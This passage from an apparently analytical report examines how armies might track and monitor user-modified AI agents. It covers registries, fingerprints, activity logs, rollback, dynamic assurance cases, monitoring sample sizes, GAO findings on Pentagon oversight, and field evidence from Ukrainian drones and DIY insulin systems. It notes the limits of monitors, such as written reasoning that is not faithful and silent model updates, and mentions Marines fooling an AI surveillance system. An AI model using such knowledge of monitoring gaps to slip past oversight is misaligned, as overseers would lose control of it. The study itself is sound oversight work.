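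*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five schemes for listing and identifying agents. In A2A, one of the simplest, an agent's owner publishes a file listing the agent's name, location and abilities at a standard web address. This helps other agents find it, but readers have to trust the owner to describe it accurately. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID instead keeps a directory that the organisation manages, which would suit an army better. The NANDA index lets outsiders verify claims about an agent's abilities, and is meant for agents that change often.

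A digital signature can add some protection by proving who published a version of an agent and that nobody has altered it since. *AgentHub* (2025) proposes a public registry of agents modeled on software libraries such as Maven Central, which requires publishers to sign everything they upload. A signature doesn't show that an agent is good, because builders can sign bad agents too.

### Component lists and fingerprints

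A software bill of materials lists every component of a program and its version. When someone finds a flaw in a component, the owner can look up which programs contain it. Newer lists for AI also cover models, datasets and configurations.

Quessada-Vial (2026), in *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, argues that these lists still leave out much of what determines an agent's behaviour, such as its prompts, tools and policies. The paper compares five commercial platforms that developers use to manage and monitor language models. All five keep old versions of prompts and record each run, but none has a built-in way to save a whole configuration as a baseline that nobody can alter. A unit could therefore recover last month's prompts but might struggle to identify which tools and documents went with them.

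Quessada-Vial, who works for the consultancy PwC, proposes a common description for agents built with different software, and a procedure for working out what a change affects. Each component has an impact level, and a change to one component raises the level of those that depend on it. Levels never fall, so with three levels (unaffected, check and retest), ten components allow at most twenty rises before the procedure stops. Quessada-Vial proves that it always ends with the same result. In Schnurr's example of the hospital with four linked systems, the procedure would mark the ward alarms for a check after an update to the risk estimates, even though nobody had changed the alarms. But the method depends on a complete record of the links, and users often make links that nobody writes down.

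Checking a digital fingerprint takes less work and still reveals a change. A standard formula called a hash function turns any text or file into a short string of characters, which serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single letter gives a completely different string, and for practical purposes no two different files have the same one. A platform could fingerprint an AI tool's instructions, data sources, tools and permissions at approval, then compare that fingerprint with a new one each day. A separate fingerprint for each part would also show which part had changed.

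A fingerprint can't show whether a change matters. Adding a space to the instructions produces a mismatch, and so does deleting the line that tells the assistant to cite its sources. An overseer who received an alert for every extra space would soon stop reading the alerts. The platform could ignore changes in spacing, which had little effect in the experiments on small models, but it would be hard to find many other changes that are safe to ignore.

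The platform also has to fingerprint the full text that the model receives. In July 2025, retired instructions from elsewhere in xAI's software reached Grok along with its normal prompt. They would have changed a fingerprint of the full text but not one of the published prompt. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* also points out that suppliers may update commercial models without notice. If the supplier keeps the same model name, a fingerprint of the configuration won't change. To detect such an update, a platform without its own copy of the model would have to ask the model the same questions every day and look for different answers.

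### Activity logs

A log records who used a tool, when, what they asked, what it answered and which other programs it called. Beyond inputs and outputs, the specialists whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed valued "decision traces", which include the agent's written reasoning and intermediate steps, and they wanted to know which permissions were active at the time. Traces are useful for finding faults, but a model's written reasoning is not always what led to its answer, so the list of programs it called is better evidence.

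The table shows which records would reveal the changes to the maintenance assistant, and which would have revealed the problem at Dhahran.

| Record | Personnel files | Messaging link | Readiness ranking | Patriot left on for 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joyce's registry | Yes, under data used | No field for it | Only if someone updates the stated problem | No |
| Component list with prompts and tools | Yes | Yes | No | No |
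| Fingerprint | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Activity log | Yes, once the assistant opens them | Yes, once it sends a message | Yes, in the words of the request | Yes, if it includes the last restart |

Only the log would show all four, because the other records describe the system rather than its use, but somebody still has to read it. At Dhahran a single number would have been enough, and a display could have shown it in red after 20 hours. But the request for a ranking would be one line among thousands, and software that searched for unusual requests would have to recognise it however the staff officer worded it.

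Logs also can't show what a commander did with an answer, and they don't mark which answers were wrong. They can show exactly how many times soldiers used a tool, but not its error rate.

### Rolling back and switching off

An overseer who finds a bad version needs a way to remove it. Rollback returns a tool to an earlier configuration, but it works only if somebody saved that whole configuration. It also leaves the effects of the bad version in place. If the assistant has sent a wrong readiness ranking to five company commanders, restoring last week's settings won't retract it. The specialists in Elsayed and Jones's study feared agents that keep running with no clear owner to stop them. Write access, meaning permission to change data, adds to that fear because an agent that has it may do harm nobody can reverse.

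A tool is easier to switch off if it exists in only one place. On a platform where users share and copy agents, one unit may switch off the original while a dozen copies keep running elsewhere, some under new names. The platform would have to record which agent each copy came from, so that its owner could stop the original and all its copies, or at least warn the people who use the copies.

People also hesitate to switch off something they rely on. During the Gulf War, crews had to shut a Patriot battery down for an hour or two to install each of six new software versions. No crew wants to be without its radar while missiles are arriving. A 90-second restart is much easier to accept. A tool's designers can also make a shutdown less disruptive by giving users something to fall back on. For the maintenance assistant, that could be last week's records and a spreadsheet.

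### Assurance cases that lapse

An assurance case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, under certain assumptions. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence, and people who manage each change. With agents, the prompts, tools and models may all change, and AI may have produced some of the evidence. Changes may also come too fast for anyone to update the argument by hand.

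A dynamic assurance case links each claim to the assumptions behind it, and software monitors those assumptions while the system runs. If an assumption stops being true, the claim lapses until someone produces new evidence. For the maintenance assistant, the claim that the officer catches most errors might depend on every summary going to the officer first and containing only maintenance records. The messaging link would break the first assumption, and the personnel files would break the second. The claim that the summaries match the records might still hold for the maintenance entries, so testers would not have to start over.

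*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes monitors that detect broken assumptions during operation. A method called ReASSURE then identifies which parts of the assurance argument an update affects and uses cost estimates to prioritize which evidence to renew.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) adjusts confidence in a claim by degrees as monitoring results come in. Subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which always add up to one. In the usual formula, *r* observations that support the claim and *s* that contradict it leave an uncertainty of 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). Ten graded summaries leave an uncertainty of 0.17, and 390 leave 0.005. If an edit makes all the old observations irrelevant, both counts return to zero and the uncertainty returns to one.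 It is harder to decide how many old observations still count after a small edit, and the formula doesn't cover this.

The *Structured Approach* paper gives a template for the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe" after an update. The template requires a formal change procedure, safety indicators within preset limits, a record of who approved the update, and no statistically significant decline from the earlier version. That last condition is too easy to meet when data are scarce. With 20 graded uses, a tester would more than four times in five miss a doubling of the error rate from 2 to 4 per cent, and the update would pass. A better standard, which Fibresolve's manufacturer had to meet, requires evidence that the new version is not much worse.

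There is little experience of using these methods on systems that users keep changing. *Structured Approach* includes only one real case, a pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers of government tenders. That case uses the template for comparing a system with people, not the one for updates. In all dynamic cases, software can also watch only the assumptions that somebody has listed, a weakness that Dhahran illustrates. The Patriot's designers assumed short run times because crews would have to move to avoid detection, and an engineer listing the assumptions behind the clock might never have thought of that one.

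### How many graded uses a monitor needs

Suppose a tool had a 2 per cent error rate in its original tests, and its overseer wants to know if the rate rises to 4 per cent. Somebody has to grade a sample of its answers, since the log alone won't show which ones are wrong. In a sample of 390, the overseer would expect about 8 errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one. A reasonable rule is to raise an alarm at 13 or more errors. This rule would give a false alarm about one time in twenty if the rate were still 2 per cent, and would detect a rise to 4 per cent almost four times in five.

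The figure of 390 comes from a standard formula for a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power:

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) / (0.04 − 0.02)]² ≈ 390

The formula treats the old rate of 2 per cent as exactly known. If the overseer also has to estimate that rate from a sample, they need about 900 graded answers from each version.

Few local tools will ever reach 390 uses. By mid-April 2026, the agents on GenAI.mil had run an average of about eleven times each. The maintenance assistant, which writes one summary a week, would take seven and a half years. A tool that soldiers use fifty times a day would get there in eight days, but at five minutes an answer, grading them all would take more than 32 hours. If the unit grades one answer in ten, the result will take about eleven weeks, and the faulty version will have given about 156 wrong answers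 by then.

A small unit can still detect a large change. If it raises an alarm at three errors, about 40 graded answers are enough to notice a rise in the error rate from 2 to 10 per cent. This is a reason for the unit to spend its limited time on errors that would do serious harm, and to leave slower declines to somebody with more data.

The platform's owner has more data and can pool answers from many agents. Four graded answers from each of a hundred agents would be enough to detect a doubling of the error rate that affects all of them, such as one caused by a bad update to the model they share. The pooled data would not reveal a fault in one agent, because if that agent's error rate rose from 2 to 4 per cent, the pooled rate would rise only from 2 to 2.02 per cent.

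Repeated checks also produce false alarms. An overseer who applies this test to twenty separate batches from a tool that is working properly has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Statistical corrections can reduce that chance by making the test stricter, but a stricter test needs still more graded answers to detect the same rise.

### What the Pentagon counts

GAO examined what the Pentagon knows about its own AI in a report of 14 October 2026 on Responsible AI, the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. As of February 2026, officials had counted 378 AI use cases across the department. They told GAO the real number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. Most federal agencies have to submit an inventory of their AI use cases, but GAO notes that the Department of Defense is exempt.

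The 378 use cases and the 103,000 agents that users had built by April are counts of different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the Pentagon overlooked nearly all the agents. A use case is a situation in which an organisation employs AI, such as finding objects in drone video. In an earlier review of civilian agencies, GAO also counted planned uses, which may not exist yet. An agent is a particular set of instructions, data and tools. "Drafting staff documents" could be one use case that involves ten thousand agents, and a single agent could serve several use cases.

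A list of use cases shows senior officials what the department wants AI for and where a failure might do harm. It can't show that a clerk has connected an agent to the personnel files, because the use case stays the same. Even with a complete list, the department would also need a registry of the agents under each use case, with a version history for each important one.

The office responsible for Responsible AI lacks the staff to build this alone. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that it had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The armed services and agencies do most of the review work themselves, but the council through which they are supposed to coordinate did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

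Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) gives more detail from GAO's findings on the gap in the council's meetings. Officials blamed the gap on other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department had problems during the gap that they thought the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble learning what others were doing while it set up its own oversight. The council has met again since, but it still has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets, and GAO thinks it could stop meeting again. The Pentagon agreed to write a charter and to address the staffing.

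GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use case each. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after fielding, and three didn't know. Ten cases can't represent the whole department, and GAO collected the answers in the summer of 2025, before GenAI.mil opened.

### The cost of being watched

Logs can also be used against the people whose questions they record. Soldiers ask AI tools for help with evaluations, disciplinary cases and medical paperwork. If they think a superior will read their questions, some will ask fewer, and others will turn to public chatbots. A central store of logs is also a target for enemies, who could copy it and learn what hundreds of headquarters were worried about.

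A platform can avoid some of this by handling each type of record differently. It could collect a list of connected tools and a fingerprint for every agent, since these reveal little about anyone. It could keep the text of requests for a short time and open it only after an incident, or remove the names before anyone grades a sample. But the text of the request is the only record of the readiness ranking, so an army that protects its soldiers' privacy this way will learn about some new uses late.

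Reports from users are less intrusive, but people have reasons to keep quiet. After the suspension of VECTOR, a sergeant could easily conclude it is safer not to draw attention to a tool. Others stop reporting because no one acts on their reports. Leveson and colleagues mention that six months before the 1994 shootdown, helicopter pilots complained that fighters were locking radar onto them too often. The pilots wanted radios that could reach the fighters, and got them only after the accident.

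Unreported errors also distort the figures. If a tool is wrong 2 per cent of the time and users report one error in ten, the overseer will see an error rate of 0.2 per cent. If the true rate then doubles while users lose interest and report only one error in twenty, the overseer will still see 0.2 per cent. A campaign to encourage reporting could make an unchanged tool look worse. Reports are a good way to find out what kinds of error occur, but measuring how often they occur requires grading a random sample of outputs.

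Users are more likely to cooperate if they get something in return. Paparone and Topic suggest linking each rule electronically to a history of why the Army made it and a place to ask the responsible office questions. A platform could do the same for its settings. The sergeant could have learned from a note beside the messaging link what the testers had assumed and whom to ask about changing the link.

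## Using field experience as evidence of safety

If a thousand soldiers have used an assistant for three months and nobody has reported a serious error, its builder may well argue that it needs no further testing. Armies and regulators sometimes accept this argument. Ukraine sends drones to the front after little official testing and relies on its units to find the faults. In the United States, the FDA cleared an insulin-dosing app first developed by people with diabetes and their families. Part of the evidence came from people who had built the app for themselves.

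### The argument for releasing first

Testing takes time, and people can die while they wait for a tool that works. Suppose a tool would save two lives a month and a full test would take six months, so that waiting costs twelve lives. Suppose also that there is a one in ten chance of a hidden fault that the test would find, and that such a fault would kill thirty people before users noticed and stopped. Releasing the tool at once then costs three lives on average. In general, early release does less harm if

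*b* × *T* > *q* × *h*

where *b* is the number of lives the tool saves each month, *T* is the length of the test in months, *q* is the chance of a hidden fault, and *h* is the number of people it would kill before somebody stopped it. Much depends on *h*. It is small if users notice a fault on the first day and can switch the tool off, but it may be very large if wrong answers look like right ones. The calculation also treats *b* as known, although finding out whether a tool helps at all is usually one purpose of the test.

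Field use also exposes a system to conditions that testers can't reproduce. Israeli crews discovered the Patriot's clock error because they ran their batteries for longer than the designers had expected. Testers can't test a system against a form of jamming that the enemy hasn't used yet, or recreate all the meals, illnesses and bad nights that a person with diabetes has in a year.

Rushing AI into the field can also slow its adoption, since soldiers avoid equipment they don't trust. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), written by a former Army aviation officer, supports faster adoption but argues that the Pentagon should modernise its testing rather than eliminate it.

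### Changing drones at the front

Ukraine's drone units show how fast an army can learn from using its equipment. Berthelsen and Hartmann (2026), in *User Innovation in Military Drone Development*, applied von Hippel's theory of user innovation to press reports and policy papers on the war. In 2022 soldiers bought hobby drones and adapted them with help from volunteers. Drone battalions later set up their own workshops, each with ten to twelve technical specialists. If the enemy starts jamming a frequency, a workshop can sometimes get the battalion's drones working again within hours.

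Units share their changes in Signal and Telegram groups that manufacturers also read. Some manufacturers send engineers to live with a unit, and soldiers or former soldiers founded many of the successful ones. Companies also hear about problems when they train pilots. When a unit's idea works, a manufacturer can produce it in quantity. *Inside Ukraine's Battlefield Innovation Loop* (Buchatskiy and Honcharuk, 2026) describes a platoon commander who sends a manufacturer a 15-second video of a failure and, in ideal conditions, gets a fix within days. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk, who both work for a Ukrainian defence institute, add that companies that sell mainly to Western governments respond more slowly.

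Soldiers have updated AI models in the same way. In mid-2022, new Russian camouflage confused the software that Ukrainian drones used to recognise troops. West, Keene and colleagues report in *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability* that soldiers and volunteer programmers retrained the model on new pictures and sent out a corrected version within days. They write for the Australian Army and want its forces to be able to do this, but they warn that such a change may skip quality checks and leave units with different versions of the same system. The drones' renewed ability to find camouflaged troops also wouldn't show whether the retrained model had become worse at recognising anything else.

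The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Simplified write-offs of equipment and streamlined UAV reconfiguration* describes rules that let a unit's commander approve changes to a drone's configuration by signing one document. Units used to need permission from the Logistics Forces Command. The commander therefore knows about the change, whereas nobody in charge of the battalion's maintenance assistant knew about the changes made to it. But the document is for tracking property. It records which parts the unit has used, and the rules don't require a test of the new configuration.

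Other armies may not get the same results from the same freedom. Berthelsen and Hartmann stress that Ukraine drafted many software engineers, drone hobbyists and other technical workers, then concentrated them in specialist units. The clerk and the sergeant who changed the maintenance assistant had no such unit to support them.

### What official testing remains

Ukraine has shortened its official checks as well. Drones can enter service after a joint test by government departments, or after officials have only reviewed the manufacturer's declared performance figures, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Ministry announces introduction of simplified procedure for admission to operation*. The manufacturer's own quality certificate is enough for purchasing, and the manufacturer bears full responsibility for quality, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence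 streamlines weapons codification*.

In September 2026 Ukraine's government tested add-ons that let a drone guide itself to a moving vehicle after the pilot lets go of the controls. Each of seven manufacturers had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed and were recommended for purchase. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, calls this the first large-scale test of such guidance with a single scenario and clear criteria. Units were already using more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision against enemy targets.

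Two hits out of three is weak evidence of reliability. A system that hits half the time has a 50 per cent chance of passing such a test, while one that hits 80 per cent of the time has about a 10 per cent chance of failing it. The test can screen out products that hardly work and, unlike use at the front, it gives every manufacturer the same task. The ministry's announcement doesn't mention jamming, decoys or vehicles the drone should have left alone.

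People still limit what a faulty system can do. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI at the front performs narrow functions, such as tracking a target, and that humans keep control of decisions to kill. This makes limited testing easier to defend. The protection is incomplete, because some drones fly the rest of the way on their own once the pilot has confirmed a target.

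### Insulin systems that patients built

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and have to dose themselves every day. Too little insulin damages the body over time and can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, while too much can make a person lose consciousness. By the early 2010s, patients could wear a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, but no product on sale used the sensor's readings to both raise and lower the pump's dose. Dana Lewis, who has diabetes, built such a system with Scott Leibrand, and in 2015 they published the design as OpenAPS. Other users, whose slogan was "We are not waiting", wrote AndroidAPS for Android phones and Loop for iPhones.

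The developers of do-it-yourself insulin dosing systems shared code and instructions instead of a finished device, so each person built a copy and took responsibility for it. Volunteers answered questions online and corrected the code when somebody found a fault. But in May 2019 the FDA warned against unauthorised systems after a patient needed treatment for an insulin overdose. The patient had used an unauthorised program to process readings from an authorised sensor and had passed the results to an unauthorised dosing system.

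Early studies of these systems were encouraging but small. In *Safety and glycemic outcomes of do-it-yourself AndroidAPS*, Gawrecki, Zozulinska-Ziolkiewicz and colleagues (2021) followed twelve people who used AndroidAPS for twelve weeks, with safety as the main outcome. None had ketoacidosis or a fall in glucose severe enough that they needed help. The share of the day they spent in the recommended glucose range rose from 68 to 79 per cent. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* also describes a study in which 30 people on home-built systems spent 78.5 per cent of the time in range, compared with 68.2 per cent for 38 people on a commercial system. But people willing to build a medical device at home probably also pay unusual attention to their diabetes, which may explain some of the difference.

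A larger study of Loop, by John Lum and colleagues, followed 558 adults and children for six months. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* reports that participants' time in range rose by 1.6 hours a day, to 73 per cent. Severe lows fell from 181 to 18.7 per 100 person-years, a drop too large to accept without question. The first figure covered the three months before the study and relied on participants' memories. People are also more likely to try a new treatment after a bad few months. The study had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how much of the improvement was due to Loop.

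The CREATE trial, published by Mercedes Burnside and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022, supplied that comparison. Researchers at four sites in New Zealand randomly assigned 97 children and adults to one of two treatments for 24 weeks. One group of 44 used a phone app with an open-source dosing algorithm, and the other 53 people used a sensor and a pump without the automation. Time in range rose from 61 to 71 per cent with the open-source system and fell from 58 to 55 per cent without it. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or 3 hours and 21 minutes a day, with a plausible range of about 9 to 19 points.

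Nobody in either group in CREATE had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis, although two people left the open-source group because of connection problems. Everyone in that group used the same combination of app, pump and sensor, so the result doesn't cover every version that people build at home. Because the system was assigned at random, the trial suggests that volunteers' enthusiasm wasn't the main reason for the earlier gains. The gain was larger than in the Loop study, perhaps because Loop's users had less room to improve.

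### From shared code to Tidepool Loop

In 2018 Tidepool, a Californian non-profit, announced that it would seek FDA authorisation for a version of Loop. A regulator can't assess code that anyone may change the next day, so Tidepool had to choose one version and specify which kinds of pump and sensor it could work with. It documented the requirements, hazards and tests, and limited the settings users could enter. It also became the manufacturer, with a legal duty to investigate complaints, report serious injuries and control later changes.

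Tidepool supported its application with data from the Loop study. The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop in January 2023 for people aged six and over, about two years after Tidepool applied. The first pump to use it went on sale in the United States in 2025. By then, several companies were selling their own automated systems.

Field experience therefore replaced part of the usual evidence. It showed how hundreds of people fared with Loop in daily life, while Tidepool tested whether the fixed version met its specification. The clearance doesn't extend to the original Loop, which people can still build and alter at home. A user who changes the dosing code can't rely on Tidepool's clearance, even if most of the program is the same.

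### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a tool fails in a share *p* of its uses, and that one failure doesn't make another more or less likely. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record is called the 95 per cent upper bound:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After n uses without a failure, an overseer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 uses without a failure, the bound is therefore about 1 per cent. If one of the 300 uses fails, it rises to 1.6 per cent. Supporting a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 uses without a failure, or more than eleven years for a tool that people use fifty times a week.

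| Clean record | Failure rate it can rule out |
|---|---|
| 12 people on AndroidAPS for 12 weeks, no severe low | Above about 22 per cent of people |
| 44 people on CREATE's system for 24 weeks, no severe low | Above about 7 per cent of people |
| 52 weekly summaries from an unchanged maintenance assistant | Above about 6 per cent of summaries |
| 50 uses a week, with a relevant change every week | Above about 6 per cent of uses, however many years it runs |
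| 50 uses a week for a year, with no relevant change | Above about 0.1 per cent of uses |

The two insulin studies had clean records partly because they were small. In the larger Loop study, severe lows did occur.

The last two rows describe the same number of uses. A tool that people use 50 times a week without a failure has 2,600 clean uses after a year. But if its builder alters it every Monday, the current version never has more than 50, and the upper bound on its failure rate never falls below about 6 per cent. Anyone who wants to count uses of earlier versions has to argue that the changes were irrelevant to the failure in question.

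It is easier to argue that earlier field experience still applies after a change for some failures than for others. If fixed software rules prevent an assistant from sending messages, new instructions don't weaken those rules, so last month's record of no unwanted messages still counts. Last month's record of accurate summaries may not, because a new instruction can make a model less accurate. Small models lost most of their accuracy in arithmetic when given one extra rule about rounding. A regression test can support the claim that a change made no difference, but thirty clean answers only rule out failure rates above about 10 per cent.

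Uses also have to be independent. If a clerk asks the same ten questions every week, 300 clean uses may provide little more information than ten. They could support the 3/*n* bound for those ten questions but provide almost no evidence about an eleventh.

### Failures that nobody counts

The formula also assumes that people notice and report every failure. If they report only a share *d* of failures, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). When users report one failure in ten, 300 uses without a complaint rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent. One in ten is a generous assumption for failures that are hard to notice, such as a well-written summary that leaves out a broken axle.

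Soldiers may also hide the modification itself. Berthelsen and Hartmann cite an earlier study that found 51 innovations by soldiers in one company-sized military unit and 19 in another. Many soldiers keep such work from their superiors. If the Army doesn't know that a tool exists, it won't hear about the tool's failures. Manufacturers have their own reasons to keep problems private. Ukrainian soldiers testing the HX-2, an AI-equipped drone from the German company Helsing, told reporters that it had shortcomings they did not want to make public, according to DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026). They were reporting these shortcomings to the manufacturer, which helps it improve the drone but doesn't help another army decide whether to buy it.

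Even an honest count of failures means little without the total number of attempts. In Jajcay (2025), *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, a former Slovak officer reports that during six months with a Ukrainian drone team, 43 per cent of the team's flights hit the intended target. The rate falls to between 20 and 30 per cent if the total includes missions that the team declined because of weather, faults or jamming, so the team must have declined between 30 and just over 50 per cent of requests. Both rates are correct, but a commander needs the lower one to judge whether help will arrive.

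The choice of total also affects how good AI guidance looks. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that AI guidance raised the success rate from about 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Developers also claim 80 per cent, according to Euromaidan Press's (2025) summary of a *Forbes* article, but a source in the article says a skilled pilot with good equipment can match that. An 80 per cent hit rate is at least four times the old rate of 10–20 per cent that CSIS reports, but less than twice the 43 per cent that Jajcay recorded. When the ministry announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold during 2026, it didn't give the number of attempts, which may also have increased tenfold.

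Ukraine has started to collect the missing mission totals. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Mission Control data*, units now record every combat mission in one system, including what did not work, and submit more than 230,000 reports a week. However, an older scheme, described in the ministry's *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes*, gives units points for hits that officials verify on video, and units can exchange these points for equipment. They therefore have less reason to document misses carefully than hits.

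### Successes that survive to be told

Berthelsen and Hartmann concede that failed innovations are almost absent from their sources. Reporters rarely hear of a modification that its inventor abandoned after a week, so the published record overstates users' skill and the safety of their work.

A DW reporter watched an HX-2 crew abort a mission. The crew had chosen a day with a good forecast, but the motor failed to start at first and then clouds came in. On the next deployment, after the reporter had left, the drone hit a truck, and the soldiers had a video of the hit. Someone who saw only the video would have counted one success in one attempt. Helsing, which makes the HX-2, said the drone had not flown often enough at the front for a fundamental assessment. The company's earlier model had also done poorly at first, but after the company responded to feedback it hit more than half of its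 targets in the area, according to a sergeant in the unit. Early failures can therefore also mislead a buyer who uses them to judge a later, improved version.

Vague descriptions of testing make the problem worse. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk note that "Tested in Ukraine" can mean that several front-line units used and corrected a system over many months, or that a drone flew once in a field near Lviv.

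### Enemies who adapt and people who never agreed

A clean record predicts future safety only if conditions stay similar. That is a weaker assumption for a drone than for an insulin pump, because an enemy studies the drone to find its weaknesses. Jamming brought down 31 per cent of the flights in Jajcay's count. The newsletter Trench Art argues that AI guidance has since largely solved that problem, because a drone can now complete its flight after losing contact with the pilot. If so, the 2025 figures are already too pessimistic, and the next Russian countermeasure could make the 2026 figures too optimistic. In an American exercise that West and colleagues describe, Marines got past an AI surveillance system by turning somersaults and hiding under cardboard boxes. The system's record of detecting people who walked normally would not have predicted that result, however long the record was.

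Enemies also look for the conditions in which a system fails and then recreate them. The failure rate can jump from almost nothing to nearly 100 per cent overnight, so an overseer should give recent uses much more weight than old ones. That leaves fewer uses to count, as modifying the system every week also does.

Field trials also create risks for people who had no say in the trials. An adult who builds an insulin system personally accepts most of the risk, though parents decide for children. Civilians near a drone's target have not agreed to any risk. Kreps recalls that in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 civilians. The ship's Aegis system had performed as designed, and investigators blamed operators who misread ambiguous signals under stress. The crew's training had not prepared them for such conditions. On a much smaller scale, a soldier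 whose commander uses an untested agent in a disciplinary case is also part of an experiment without having agreed to it.

Field records are also most likely to miss injuries to bystanders. A patient knows about a severe blood-sugar low, but a drone crew may never learn who was inside a building. Hit rates don't reveal these injuries either, because even in Jajcay's careful count, a strike on the wrong target would be counted in the same 57 per cent as a crash into a tree.

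### When field experience is enough

Field experience can replace a test before release if a failure is easy to notice, does little damage and is easy to reverse. An agent that reformats its own user's notes meets these conditions, and so do most agents that people try a few times and abandon.

For a tool that could do more harm, someone has to freeze the version before they start counting uses, or show why each change is irrelevant to the failures that matter. They also have to decide in advance what counts as a failure, record every attempt, and have someone other than the builder check a random sample of the results. The uses they count should resemble the ones they plan to allow, and should be recent if an enemy is trying to defeat the tool. A comparison with the old way of working is also valuable. CREATE could separate the system's effect from that of its users only because it had such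 a comparison.

The people at risk should consent to the trial if they can. If they can't, an independent reviewer should decide whether the likely benefit justifies exposing them, and the first release should be small enough to stop. Tests before release are still needed for failures too rare or too serious to discover by accident. For example, a programming error that causes wrong insulin doses should be found in a simulator, where possible, before any patient receives one.

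In an emergency, a commander may have to accept weaker evidence of safety. Ukraine had good reason to use AI guidance before officials had compared the products, because waiting would also have led to deaths. That urgency justifies using the products but doesn't strengthen the evidence, so the commander should still treat the tool as untested.

The battalion's maintenance assistant could build a good field record for its weekly summaries, because the officer can check each one against the repair logs. But no amount of field use would show whether its readiness ranking is right, because if the commander sends the top-ranked company, nobody finds out how the others would have done.

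## Who answers for harm done by a modified system

Some bad rankings come to light because somebody gets hurt. Suppose the sergeant who linked the maintenance assistant to the messaging system has moved to another post, and a second battalion has copied the assistant. Its staff use the copy to rank their companies by readiness. The battalion's commander sends the top-ranked company on a night convoy. The company ranks first because it seldom logs faults, and one of its trucks has a cracked brake line that nobody recorded. The truck leaves the road and injures a soldier.

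| Who | What they could know | What they could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The model's general weaknesses, but nothing about these records | Little, beyond warning buyers what the model does badly |
| Platform owner | That somebody had added a messaging link and copied the assistant | The link and the copy, until someone had reviewed them |
| Approving official | What the testers examined, and that users could change the tool later | Unreported changes, in part, by making reports a condition of approval |
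| Sergeant | That summaries now went straight to commanders | The link, by asking the maintenance officer first |
| Colleague who copied it | That the tool came from a unit with different records | Its use for rankings before anyone had tried it on local records |
| Commander | That the ranking came from an AI tool and that companies log faults differently | The accident itself, by having a mechanic inspect the trucks |

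The commander could have prevented the accident most easily but probably knew the least about the assistant's history. The platform's owner could have known the most about that history but did not know a convoy was leaving. The sergeant never offered the assistant to the second battalion, but anyone who builds a tool on a platform designed for sharing can expect others to copy it.

### Gaps, many hands and crumple zones

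Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there may be nobody to hold responsible when a learning machine does harm. Traditionally, a machine's manufacturer or operator answers for what it does. Matthias thought it unjust to hold them responsible if the machine keeps learning, because neither can predict its behaviour. In his view, society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

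In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He thought that if one chose to kill surrendering soldiers, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and meaningless to punish the weapon. Since he believed a just war requires someone to answer for each death, he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

This argument doesn't fit the maintenance assistant well, because the assistant doesn't learn from use and people made every change that led to the ranking. It fits a retrained model better, since testers can't predict even whether retraining will make the model more or less safe. But a unit can know that its model is unpredictable and that nobody has tested it since the change. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, focuses on harms that nobody foresaw. Somebody should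 have foreseen some of those harms, and for these the responsibility gap is much smaller than Matthias feared.

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a more ordinary difficulty, the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson wanted to judge each person by what they did and what they could have known, rather than blame whoever is in charge or the whole organisation equally. Judging the convoy case this way produces several small faults that seem out of proportion to the injury. Thompson later proposed making particular officials responsible for how an organisation is designed, so that someone has the job of finding such weaknesses before they combine.

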